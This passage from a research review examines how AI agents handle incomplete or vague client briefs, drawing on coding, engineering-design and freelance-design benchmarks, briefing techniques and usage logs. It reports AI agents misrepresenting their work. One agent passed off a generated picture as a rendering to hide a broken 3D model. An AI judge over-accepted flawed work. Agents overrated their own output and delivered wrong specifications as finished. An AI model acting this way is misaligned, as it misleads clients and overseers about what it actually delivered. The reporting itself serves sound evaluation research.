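Asking helped a great deal, but it didn't replace a full brief. The table can also be used to roughly separate failures caused by missing information from those caused by lack of skill. Luna failed 51 of the 100 tasks after asking and would have failed 25 with the full requirements, so about half of its failures came from missing information and half from lack of skill. For GLM-5.3 Flash, 32 failures came from missing information and 29 from lack of skill. These figures are approximate because a model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next.

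GPT-6 Astra did best after asking, with 67%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%, but these differences are within the margin of error. Astra had also helped to write the requirements and tests, which may have given it a small advantage. Li and colleagues did not run the stronger models with full requirements, so we can't split Astra's 33 failures in the same way. Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements, so many of its failed projects were nearly right.

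All the agents stopped asking questions too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. This is partly because the simulated client is less talkative than many real clients. It never volunteers an unrelated rule, and if an agent asks for all the requirements at once, it asks which part of the job the agent wants to discuss. A fuller brief, or a tool that helped the client write one, might have revealed some of the missing requirements.

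### Hearing a requirement and still getting it wrong

The models sometimes misunderstood requirements that the client had fully disclosed, and one wrong requirement is enough to fail a project. In the test of understanding, they got 2.8% to 6.4% of these requirements wrong and another 2.4% to 14.9% only partly right.

For 6% to 8% of all requirements, agents also explained the requirement correctly but then failed to build it. In one task, Luna stated that the program should report an error if it received malformed historical data, and return an empty result if the history was valid but empty. Luna's code converted whatever it received into a list before checking it. This turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty history, so the program reported no error.

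Asking an agent to restate the brief is still worthwhile, since requirements that the agents explained correctly passed their tests 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% for those they explained incorrectly. But an agent can restate a requirement correctly and fail to meet it. It could tell the clinic's manager that the nurse forbids fabric and then put a fabric chair on the furniture list, so somebody should check the list against the restatement.

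### Asking first, then building

Li and colleagues also let Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash alternate between asking questions and building. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Their understanding scores fell too, so the problem was not only in the code. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later.

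This can be reconciled with HiL-Bench, where most gaps became visible only after the agent had started exploring, because SWE-Clar's agents can explore the files before they finish asking. "Asking first" in SWE-Clar therefore means reading, asking and then building. That is a sensible order to request from an agent, at least when the client already knows what they want. The comparison covers only two models, and stronger ones may be better at revising half-finished work.

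The real clients and freelancers also settled a lot early. In conversations where requirements came up after the initial request, on average 69.2% of them appeared in the first quarter. That quarter is measured from the first message to the last, so the figure doesn't show how much of the software had been built by then. About three in ten of these requirements surfaced later, some perhaps because the client had only just thought of them.

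SWE-Clar can't reproduce a client changing a requirement partway through the work. Where that had happened, Li and colleagues used the final version of the requirement, so the simulated client has it from the first question. They list changing requirements as future work.

They also excluded design-oriented jobs whose results are hard to score objectively. The remaining jobs, like the tasks in the benchmarks with deleted details, have requirements that a program can test.

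### Fifty briefs for load-bearing parts

Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, gave agents 50 written briefs for parts such as motor mounts and brackets and had them turn each one into a specification for topology optimisation. In this method, software computes where to put a limited amount of material so that a part deforms as little as possible under load. The specification includes the size of the block of material, where it is held, where and how hard it is pushed, and which regions must stay solid or empty.

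Forty of the briefs were complete. Seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three described problems with no sensible solution, such as a part whose supports leave it free to move. The agent should refuse those three. The table shows what GPT-6.1-Sol did under different conditions. An outcome counts as correct if the specification matches the intended one or the agent rightly refuses.

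| What the agent could do | Correct outcomes out of 50 | Wrong specifications delivered as finished | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write from the brief alone | 37 | 1 | none |
| The same, with format errors reported back | 42 | 4 | none |
| Use geometry tools | 44 | 6 | none |
| Use the tools and label each value's source | 42 | 8 | none |
| Use the tools and ask freely | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Use the tools, label values, and ask only about assumed ones | 47 | 3 | 6 |

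The geometry tools let the agent construct the part's regions, check them and view a picture of the set-up. They raised the number of correct outcomes from 37 to 44, but the remaining failures were harder to spot. Without the tools, 12 of the 13 failures were easy to spot because the agent produced an invalid file or refused a brief it should have answered. With the tools, all six failures looked like finished work. The share of finished specifications that were wrong therefore rose from 1 of 35 to 6 of 47.

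The agent's instructions probably contributed to this. It had tools but no way to ask about missing facts, so it had to assume them, whereas the agent without tools was free to refuse. Five of the six wrong specifications contained a bad guess about something the brief left out. In the sixth case, the brief was complete, but the agent added solid supports that were not in it.

The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the evidence for the wrong deliveries. One of the two researchers ruled on disputed answers, and before those rulings the gain could easily have been due to chance. The agent reached 42 when it was told about format errors but had no geometry tools.

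### How a solver can certify the wrong part

After the agent writes a specification, a program applies 13 checks to it, such as whether the supports hold the part still. A solver then designs the part and issues a certificate if the design has settled, the equations balance to within a small error, the amount of material is right, and the solid and empty regions are where the specification puts them. It also confirms that the computer did not run short of graphics memory.

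These tests compare the design only with the specification, so they can't catch a specification that misstates the brief. If an engineer wants a bracket to resist a sideways push but the agent specifies a downward push, the solver will design a good bracket for the downward push and certify it.

All six wrong specifications passed the 13 checks. Yang and Wang also planted faults in correct specifications to test the checks. The checks caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds they were written to detect, but only 21 of 226 faults that made the specification differ from what the engineer wanted. The certificate can also miss errors. One of the impossible briefs puts a load inside a region that must stay empty. With the checks switched off, the solver certified a design that deformed about 380 million times as much as one for the corrected problem, because it treats empty space as an extremely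 soft material.

Some of the wrong specifications did more harm than others. One led to a part that deformed about 2.6 times as much as it should have under the intended load. Three others led to parts that used 3% to 10% more material than the brief allowed. The extra material made these parts slightly stiffer, so they would look like improvements to anyone who didn't check how much was used.

The software around the agent also departed from the brief. In sessions that reached a finished design, it used a grid two to eight times finer than the specification stated. In this system, a finer grid also changes how small the details of the design can be. Yang and Wang point out that the engineer accepts the stated resolution, not the finer one.

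The clinic could have the same problem with a much simpler check. A spreadsheet can confirm that the furniture costs less than £30,000 and the plan has 24 seats, but not that new furniture will stop the complaints.

### Labelling what the agent assumed

As a safeguard, the agent could label every value as stated in the brief, derived from it, or assumed. The client can then skip the stated values and concentrate on the assumptions. In a plan for the clinic, the agent would label the 24 seats as stated, the price limit for each chair as derived from the budget, and the fabric upholstery as assumed.

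The labels were not much help in telling wrong specifications from correct ones. They appeared on all eight wrong specifications that the labelling agent delivered, but also on most of the correct ones. An agent has to assume something in nearly any job, and a harmless assumption gets the same label as a harmful one. A client who sees "assumed" on almost every plan may soon stop reading it. Labelling also didn't make the agent more accurate. It got 42 briefs right with labels and 44 without.

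The labels were more useful for deciding what to ask about.

### What the questions fixed, and how many it took

In this experiment, the agent asks a question by offering two to four readings of the brief, with the values filled in. The simulated client has the intended specification and picks the matching reading. If none matches, it says so and supplies the missing fact. Even a badly aimed question therefore gets a useful answer, which an unprepared engineer might not be able to give.

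With this all-knowing client, GPT-6.1-Sol got all 50 briefs right. It asked 59 questions, 14 about the seven incomplete briefs and 45 about 26 of the 40 complete ones. Asking corrected six errors made by the agent that had to guess, five on incomplete briefs and one on a complete brief. Most of the 45 questions about complete briefs were probably needless, although Yang and Wang did not check whether the brief already answered each one.

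When the agent could ask only about values it had labelled as assumed, it asked six questions, none of them about complete briefs, and got 47 specifications right. The other 53 questions led to three more correct specifications, or about 18 questions for each one. By the value-of-information rule, asking that many questions is worthwhile if the error would otherwise end up in a broken bracket, but not if the engineer would notice it at a glance in the first picture.

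Claude Opus 5.5, which was also free to ask questions, asked only seven and got 46 briefs right. In two of its four errors, it guessed a load it could have asked about. In the other two, it mixed up units, which asking about a missing fact would not have fixed. The difference of four briefs between the models could be due to chance.

Yang and Wang state that the perfect score is an upper limit and does not show how the agent would do with real engineers. The briefs also give axes, coordinates and the share of material to keep, so whoever wrote them had already decided that the answer was a part of a certain size under a certain load. An engineer who says only that a machine rattles has not made that decision, and 13 checks and a certificate would not help the engineer decide whether the machine needs a new bracket.

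### Design jobs judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of work that SWE-Clar leaves out. It has 240 projects, most of them supplied by freelancers, in fields such as graphic design, architecture, interior design, 3D modelling and video. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished version. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

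According to Scale Labs, which helped create the index, three human evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of work as at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, which are a kind of brief. These were underspecified, because the researchers found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

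The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the current rate is probably higher.

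Most of the failures that evaluators recorded were failures of skill rather than misreadings of what the client wanted. Mazeika and colleagues sorted about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents and found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. A piece of work could have several faults. An agent that delivers eight seconds of video when the brief asks for eight minutes, for example, has failed to meet an explicit requirement.

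We can't conclude that understanding the client is a small problem, though, because the researchers removed most of it in advance. They excluded work that depends on contact with the client, asked the freelancers for missing material until each brief was complete, and told the agents, "Do not ask any questions." The index therefore measures how well agents work from a complete brief, and even then Fable 5 failed on more than four projects in five.

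A "complete" brief can still leave out basic information about the client. One of the published briefs asks for three designs for a bathroom and six furniture layouts for the rest of the flat. It specifies the number of views, the file formats and the minimum image size in pixels, and tells the designer to pick the final layout. It doesn't mention who lives in the flat, how they use the rooms or how much they can spend. Like the Dutch architects' long briefs, it is detailed but omits what matters most to the people who will use the building. The evaluators are not the client, so they can't tell whether a layout suits the household, and they might not mark down an agent that furnished the flat for a couple when a family of five lived there.

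### A picture in place of a design

The Center for AI Safety's update shows how newer agents handled three design briefs. In one, a client wanted an existing engagement ring redesigned around a marquise-cut stone, with a 3D model and photorealistic images. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The brief was clear about what the client wanted, so the flaw was due to the agent's lack of skill.

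GPT-5.5's work on a floor plan and bathroom is harder to classify. It delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was malformed and had no surface textures. GPT-5.5 lacked the skill to make the model, but the picture hid this and appeared to meet the brief. A client who asks for an image of a new bathroom wants to see a room that a builder can build. At the clinic, a generated image of a calm, spacious waiting room might show so much space between the chairs that 24 of them would not fit.

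An AI judge tended to miss such problems. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens both versions of the work and compares them as a client might, and set its threshold to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the judge accepted far more projects than people did: 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%, and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3%. The judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to find the faked bathroom, and current agents are weak at using that sort of software.

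Agents are also too optimistic about their own work. The Center for AI Safety therefore adds a separate critic, an agent that compares the work with the brief and sends it back until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center reports that this improves the results but doesn't say by how much. The critic can catch a missing file or a crude prong, but it has only the same brief as the first agent, so it is unlikely to catch a requirement the client forgot to mention.

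### An employer tests agents on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested agents on jobs its own staff do. Because Epoch both wants the work and judges it, evaluators don't have to imagine a client. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents have to gather context themselves, as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% of the available marks.

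A few weeks later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, the analysis of a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A high score on standard benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do a particular employer's work.

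Some of the weaknesses are partly a matter of skill and partly a matter of understanding intent. In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings. To do that well, an agent has to know what the employer's readers care about, which a brief written for an employee rarely explains. The models also reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Designers also tend to hold on to their first idea, but a colleague or client usually gets a chance to object before the work is finished.

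Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so an agent's opinion is worth little when one of the drafts is its own. If the clinic's manager has one layout from an agent and another from a designer, the receptionist who watches patients use the room every day would be a better judge than the agent.

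## Trials of techniques for drawing out what a client wants

Researchers have tried workshops, questionnaires, editable diagrams and longer prompts to convey more of a client's intent. They have usually measured whether people liked the process, and much less often whether it improved the finished work.

### Briefing workshops

By 1998, ten years of building research on client briefing had led to little practical improvement. Smith, Kenley and Wyatt (1998), in *Evaluating the client briefing problem*, tried three briefing techniques in the design studio of a university school of architecture and building, then surveyed the architecture students about them. They concluded that no single technique was likely to be best for every job, and that a team should identify the client's strategic objectives whichever technique it uses.

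A survey of students can't show whether their designs would have suited a client better. The students' answers may also partly reflect the studio's general resistance to analytical methods, rather than the merits of these techniques.

Two of the three researchers went on to develop strategic needs analysis, a series of workshops in which everyone with a stake in a project works out what the organisation needs before design begins. Smith, Wyatt and Jackson, in *A method for strategic client briefing*, report using it on six projects with real clients, and again they surveyed the participants afterwards. Smith and Wyatt (2006), in *Project Inception*, describe a later case, a new library and community centre for a council near Melbourne:

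1. Participants listed 17 concerns, such as better access and a civic presence, and refined them to 15.
2. They rated the concerns, and software grouped similar ones into three options. One stressed a workable building, one the council's profile and finances, and one the community's sense of ownership.
3. They added two unconventional options, a high-rise and a transport hub.
4. Each participant scored the five options privately on a laptop, which makes it harder for a senior manager to sway the others.
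5. A second workshop five days later settled on a strategy for the brief, which states what the building must achieve instead of listing rooms and floor areas.

The library opened at the end of 2005. With no comparison project, we can't tell whether ordinary briefing would have produced a worse one.

The workshop participants were also supposed to consider whether the council needed a building at all. But a council report had already recommended redeveloping the library, the participants dismissed the option of doing nothing, and all five options they scored included a library. A similar workshop at the clinic would bring the nurse and the manager together, so the ban on fabric would probably come up. But if the invitation said "new waiting room", the participants might still consider only options that involve furniture.

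### Whether to freeze the brief

Architects and clients have long disagreed about when a brief should stop changing. Designing Buildings' *Dynamic briefing for building design*, an article written for a 2013 competition, sets out the arguments.

The main argument for freezing the brief early is that late changes are expensive. They require redrawing documents and redoing work, and they are a major source of disputes and lawsuits. The 2008 edition of RIBA's plan of work therefore froze the brief at the end of design development.

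The case against these techniques is that requirements change anyway. Nutt argued in 1993 that nobody can predict a client's future needs with confidence. Othman later identified 30 separate causes of late changes to briefs. Several of the most influential, such as new regulations and unavailable materials, are not caused by careless briefing, and no amount of early questioning would have revealed them. Barrett and Stanley add that clients learn as a project goes on, so their requirements may change too. If nobody notices, the client may be dissatisfied with the building even if it was built efficiently.

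A developing brief takes time, requires a lot of information and needs support from senior managers. The article cites case studies and expert opinion, but no trial comparing projects that froze their briefs with similar projects that did not.

When to freeze a brief depends on how much work a change takes. An AI agent can redraw a waiting room in minutes, so there is little reason to freeze its brief until it is about to order the chairs. However, the agents in SWE-Clar passed far fewer tasks when they alternated between asking and building than when they asked first. A user who changes their mind halfway through might therefore do better to rewrite the brief and restart the agent, although SWE-Clar did not test this.

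### An AI that questions the client

*If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that questions clients before their first meeting with a designer. The researchers first interviewed 11 designers from ten small firms, then asked 50 people to act as clients who wanted a visual identity for their workplace, an association or a made-up project.

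Each person used one of four versions of the tool, all with the same 17 questions. Two versions were ordinary online forms, and two were chats run by an AI model, GPT-4o mini. One form and one chat took only typed answers, while the other two versions also offered choices, including lists of answers, pairs of opposite adjectives, mood boards and colours. In the chat with choices, the model generated the options from the client's earlier answers. In both chats, a typed answer shorter than 60 characters triggered a follow-up question from the model.

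A researcher who didn't know which version each person had used scored the answers from 0 to 2 for clarity, relevance and detail. The AI raised clarity scores by about 0.2 points when people typed their answers and 0.5 when they could pick from AI-generated choices. But an answer got full marks for clarity if it was in complete sentences without serious grammatical mistakes. Clients with choices could select a sentence the model had written, so part of the gain may come from the model's grammar. Paludan and colleagues report no significant effect on relevance or detail, which would be better signs that clients had revealed more.

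The mock clients found the AI versions less efficient and less dependable than the forms, and choices less dependable than typing. They complained that the chat was slow and repetitive and that they couldn't go back to correct an answer. They felt about equally prepared for the meeting whichever version they used.

At the end, the tool showed everyone their own answers, an AI summary, an AI interpretation and questions to think about. Many liked the interpretation, and one said it showed "whether the things between the lines were also understood". Another said the AI had made things up. Several wanted to edit the interpretation.

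Paludan and colleagues then showed the tool to seven of the ten firms. One designer would send it to a stranger who got in touch, but not to an existing client, because it might scare the client away. The designers wanted the questions to make clients reflect on their needs rather than define the solution. One wanted to read the client's own answers before seeing the AI's interpretation of them.

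They also worried that clients would accept the AI's interpretation uncritically. This is a particular risk with unformed requirements, because the designer may mistake a quick click on "yes, a small children's corner" for a decision.

No designer made anything from the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the tool would save any of the 100 hours. The same is true of an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that the paper summarises. Senior designers in that experiment wrote briefs faster with ChatGPT and had a better experience doing so, but the speed is useful only if the briefs are at least as good.

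### Breaking a brief into stages

Kikuchi and Ogawa (2026), in *Brief2Design*, made a tool for graphic designers who receive vague briefs. It works in three stages:

1. An AI model sorts the brief into eight cards, such as target audience, tone and restrictions, and suggests entries for anything missing.
2. It proposes objects, backgrounds, wording, lettering and layouts, most of them with preview images.
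3. The designer picks from these, and the tool combines them into one design.

Twelve designers from the researchers' own company each did four tasks, two with this tool and two with a chat interface that used the same AI models. They had 15 minutes per task to produce two different proposals for a client.

With the staged tool, designers submitted both images in 17 of 24 tasks, compared with 22 of 24 with the chat. This was partly because image generation was slow, and some designers found the submission form confusing. The staged tool led to more varied prompts in two of four comparisons, but the images were not significantly more varied in any. Kikuchi and Ogawa think their measure may have missed differences in layout. On a questionnaire about support for creativity, the staged tool scored 51.3 and the chat 54.0, not a significant difference.

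Designers rated the sorting of the brief highest, at 4.2 out of 5, and the final step of combining the parts at 3.2. One said the finished design felt disjointed. Kikuchi and Ogawa compared how varied the proposals were and how designers felt about the tool, but did not test whether a client would have preferred the results.

The client is also missing from the tool. The professionals Kikuchi and Ogawa interviewed beforehand filled in missing requirements by asking the client, looking at past projects and using their own judgement. In Brief2Design, the model suggests the missing requirements, and the designer accepts or rejects them. The cards would work better as an agenda for a phone call with the client. If the "restrictions" card for the waiting room is empty, the designer should ask the manager about restrictions before accepting a plausible one from the model.

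### An editable picture of what the AI understood

*ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets the client inspect the AI's interpretation directly. The system takes a short brief and some reference images, then draws a graph of the design it infers the client wants. Each node is a decision about purpose, concept, content or style, and each link gives a reason one decision supports another. For a book of magic tricks, one node might be "cartoon style" and another "bright blue background", with a link explaining that bright blue is typical of cartoons. The client can edit, delete or lock any node, and the system can then update the design to match.

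In the first of two studies, people recruited online described designs they wanted and supplied images. They then listed at least four features each design should have, which the system did not receive. Hegemann and colleagues analysed 280 of these design ideas. For each one, the participant rated a design made from the graph and another made directly from the brief and images.

The graph scored 4.22 out of 5 for matching the participant's idea, but writing down this interpretation did not bring the designs any closer to what people wanted. Designs made from the graph scored 3.98 and those made without it scored 4.02, a statistically equivalent result. Participants couldn't correct the graph, so the study tested the interpretation and not the benefit of inspecting it.

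The hidden features also show roughly how much a short brief leaves out. Of the features people wanted, 49% were in the brief and 35% were implied by it. The other 16% were only weakly implied by the brief, unrelated to it or in conflict with it. Some of these may have been visible in the reference images, which this comparison ignored. Others may have occurred to people only while looking for images, so the 16% probably includes both requirements people had but did not state and ones they had not yet formed when they wrote the brief.

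In the second study, people could edit the graph. Hegemann and colleagues recruited 32 people who brought their own design ideas, and analysed data from 31. Each person spent up to 15 minutes with either ToMigo or a chat interface. ToMigo scored significantly higher on questions about knowing what steps to take, with 3.88 out of 5 on one, against 3.07 for the chat. The differences on the other questions, including those about conveying and developing one's intentions, were not significant.

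In interviews, ToMigo users said they used the graph to check what the AI had understood. One treated it like a sticky note, ticking off what the system had got right. The graph is more informative than a label that marks a value as "assumed", because the user can also see why the system chose that value. Users felt more in control, but the studies do not show that they got better designs.

### Exploring before deciding

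ToMigo and Brief2Design both push the user towards a definite description, which may be premature for someone who hasn't decided what they want. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *IdeaBlocks*. They watched seven people explore ideas with image generators and found that prompts such as "various styles" gave results that were sometimes nearly random and sometimes nearly identical. Their tool lets a designer choose what to vary, where to start and how far to stray from that starting point. For the waiting room, a designer could vary the lighting, starting from table lamps and straying a long way.

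Twelve designers tried IdeaBlocks and a comparison tool. With IdeaBlocks they looked at 2.13 times as many images in the same time, and the images were 12.5% more varied. The designers searched more widely, but the results don't show whether they found anything better. A manager who needs a waiting room designed may also not want to look at twice as many images.

### Whether longer specifications help

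A client could skip these techniques and write down everything that comes to mind. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with AI models. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Then they included some requirements in a prompt, left out the rest, and checked how often the answers met each one.

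Leaving a requirement out reduced the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, but in 41.1% of cases a model still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. Models were good at guessing format requirements (70.7%) and bad at guessing conditional ones (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. A client can therefore usually leave out "start with a summary" but should say what to do when a patient arrives in a wheelchair.

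Stating every requirement caused a different problem. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. When a prompt listed 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. On average, a requirement is still more likely to be met when it is listed with 18 others than when it is left out. But each added requirement makes the others slightly less likely to be met, and adding one that the model would have met anyway has no benefit to offset this.

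Yang and colleagues also tried to improve the long prompts automatically, using the weaker Llama model. One program searched for the best subset of requirements to state, which raised the share of requirements met by 3.8% and made prompts more than 40% shorter. Another used feedback on each requirement to reword, merge and reorder them. This raised the share by 5.8%, so better organisation helped at least as much as cutting.

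Both programs need an automatic test for every requirement and many trial runs. That makes sense for a company that will use its prompt to answer thousands of customers, but not for a clinic that wants one waiting room. Relying on a model's default behavior is also risky. When developers updated their models, 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. This is another reason to keep "no fabric" in an agent's standing instructions, even if the current model always chooses vinyl.

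Newer models can follow more instructions at once but still have limits. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to 12 rules for a short text and used a program to check every rule. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Individual rules met | Texts that met every rule | Number of rules at which fewer than half the texts met them all |
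|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 18.8% | 2 |

The failures were nearly independent, so small risks compound, as they can with the several gaps in a HiL-Bench task. The order of the rules made almost no difference. Asking the model to plan first didn't help, and plan mode didn't help agents in TiGanEval either. With the chance to correct its own work or make five attempts, the model could handle only one or two more rules.

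These rules are much odder than a client's requirements. One bans the letter "e", and others fix the exact number of paragraphs. Vasileva found that adding more rules most reduced compliance with those a model has to track throughout a text, and hardly affected compliance with simple yes-or-no choices. "No fabric seats" seems to be a simple choice, while keeping a whole furniture list under £30,000 seems to require tracking, although an agent can add up the prices with a spreadsheet.

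Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews tests with far longer lists. In one, the best of 20 models included only 68% of 500 required words in a business report. In another, five models produced almost no faultless answers once there were 80 rules. Kutomanov also describes a test with ten instructions in which an AI judge gave a score of 0.657 and a program that checked the same requirements gave 0.213. It is therefore unwise to rely on another AI model to confirm that the agent has followed a long brief.

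In SWE-Clar and TiGanEval, agents did far better with the full requirements than with a partial brief, so the findings above are not a reason for a client to hide requirements from an agent. Those agents could run their software and fix what failed, while Vasileva's models mostly had to get a text right in one attempt. A long brief is worth writing if somebody can check the requirements one at a time and the client separates the few that matter most from the rest.

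According to Paludan and colleagues, Koronis and others found that numbers in a brief, such as a price range or a size, can be very effective when the client wants an appropriate design. When the client wants something new, they advise against pictures of existing solutions, which is consistent with the fixation experiments.

### Which technique for which gap

None of these trials set out to compare the four kinds of gap, so matching techniques to them takes some inference.

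| Gap | Suitable technique | What researchers have tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | A questionnaire or workshop, then a written list | Models meet a requirement more often when the prompt states it | A questionnaire would bring up the ban on fabric |
| Tacit | Pictures, or an interpretation the client can edit | People recognised their ideas in ToMigo's graph, but their designs were no closer | Correcting the interpretation would improve the design |
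| Unformed | Varied options and a brief that can still change | IdeaBlocks users saw more images, and more varied ones | Seeing more options leads to a better decision |
| Mistaken | Records, and people who see the problem first-hand | Agents in TiGanEval met more requirements when told to treat the owner's words as evidence | A workshop would correct the client's belief |

The case for these techniques is strongest for unstated requirements, because writing one down has a measured effect on the work. But nobody has shown that a particular questionnaire finds requirements that an ordinary conversation would miss.

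A single early picture may be enough to start a conversation about a tacit requirement. When a requirement is still unformed, the client should see contrasting options, such as layouts with and without a children's corner, before answering.

Tools that show clients their own intent do little to correct mistaken requirements. If the manager tells ToMigo that the dated room puts patients off, a faithful graph will link "modern furniture" to "fewer complaints", and the manager will approve it. The link at least puts the belief in writing, so the receptionist could read it and disagree.

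## How agents in daily use handle incomplete requests

In every benchmark described so far, researchers created or selected the gaps in the requests. Records of everyday work show what people leave out outside tests, and how agents respond. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers used coding agents on open-source projects. The programmers had installed a tool that logs their conversations with the agent and links them to the code they kept.

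### What the first message leaves out

Before building TiGanEval's tasks, Liu and colleagues had people read 100 of these sessions, chosen at random. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something important about the scope of the job or how to build, check or deliver it, and the user brought it up only later. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The sampled sessions also averaged 17 user messages, compared with about 13 in the current collection as a whole, which gave users more chances to add something.

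The readers then went through the later messages in the incomplete sessions, skipping those that said only "continue" or "yes", and judged whether the agent could have worked out each new requirement before the user stated it. They decided it could have in 52% of cases. They counted evidence that turned up during the session, such as error messages and the results of earlier attempts, as well as what was already in the project, although Liu and colleagues summarise the result as requirements the agent could have inferred from the project. The readers also knew what the user went on to say, which makes clues easier to see. An agent that read the same project before starting might well have found fewer than half of the missing requirements.

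At the clinic, the ban on fabric would fall in the 52% if the agent could open the cleaning policy. The children's corner would fall in the other 48%, because nobody has decided about it yet and so the agent couldn't find the decision in any file. The count doesn't separate that 48% into decisions users had yet to make and details they knew but forgot to mention.

Baumann and colleagues had an AI model sort the sessions by type of user. *Expert nitpickers*, the most common type, keep the same goal throughout and correct the details. *Vague requesters* leave decisions to the agent. *Mind changers* redirect the work partway through, and account for only 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. This is rough evidence that users seldom abandon their original goal, though a nitpicker can keep a goal and still discover its details by looking at the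 agent's work.

Raghavendra and colleagues analysed thousands of messages from SWE-chat before designing the simulated user for SWE-Interact. The typical nitpicker writes short, casual messages, cares about exact technical details, and adds requirements over several rounds until satisfied. These users may leave their first message incomplete as a way of working more than by oversight, much as marketers clarify their strategy by looking at an agency's drafts.

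Agents still waste a good deal of work. Users kept only 59% of the code that agents wrote. The rest probably included both bad code and good code that didn't do what the user wanted, but the logs don't separate the two.

The 56% count also leaves out requirements that neither the user nor the agent raised. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, the code users kept introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. The projects and users may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the agents. But few people think to add "and make it secure" to a request, and a user who doesn't notice a vulnerability won't complain about it later, so a reader of the session would mark the first instruction as complete.

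### How often agents ask and users step in

Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Users make up for this by correcting them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the work that follows it. In another 45.7%, they objected to work the agent had already done. Not every objection points to a gap in the brief, since a user who reports a broken button may have found a bug.

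Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The two studies are compatible, though they give different impressions. If users interrupt in one turn out of twenty, an agent can ask more often than that and still ask rarely.

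Anthropic takes the increase in Claude's questions on harder tasks as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but harder tasks also contain more decisions to ask about. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as plan mode could affect the figures. HiL-Bench could measure how many questions addressed a real gap because its annotators had planted the gaps, but nobody has a list of the gaps in half a million real sessions.

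The reasons for stopping are more informative than the rate. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for a large sample of stops and interruptions, and published the most common:

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude Code | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Claude Code | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
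| Claude Code | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| Claude Code | To get approval before acting | 11% |
| User | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| User | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| User | Had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| User | Wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
| User | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude Code stopped, it was much more likely to ask how to do the job than what the job was. In this it resembled Paton and Dorst's facilitator, who helps shape the solution but not the problem. The two kinds of question overlap, because offering two approaches can reveal what an unclear request means. For example, an agent that asks the clinic's manager to choose between a quiet layout and a sociable one will learn something about what "calm but not cold" means.

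Nearly a third of the interruptions came from users who had seen the agent go wrong because it lacked information they had. These users seem to have been adding requirements they had left out of the request. Only one in twenty interruptions came from a change in the requirements. This is consistent with SWE-chat, where few users changed their minds, although counting interruptions may miss users who waited until the agent had finished to raise a new idea.

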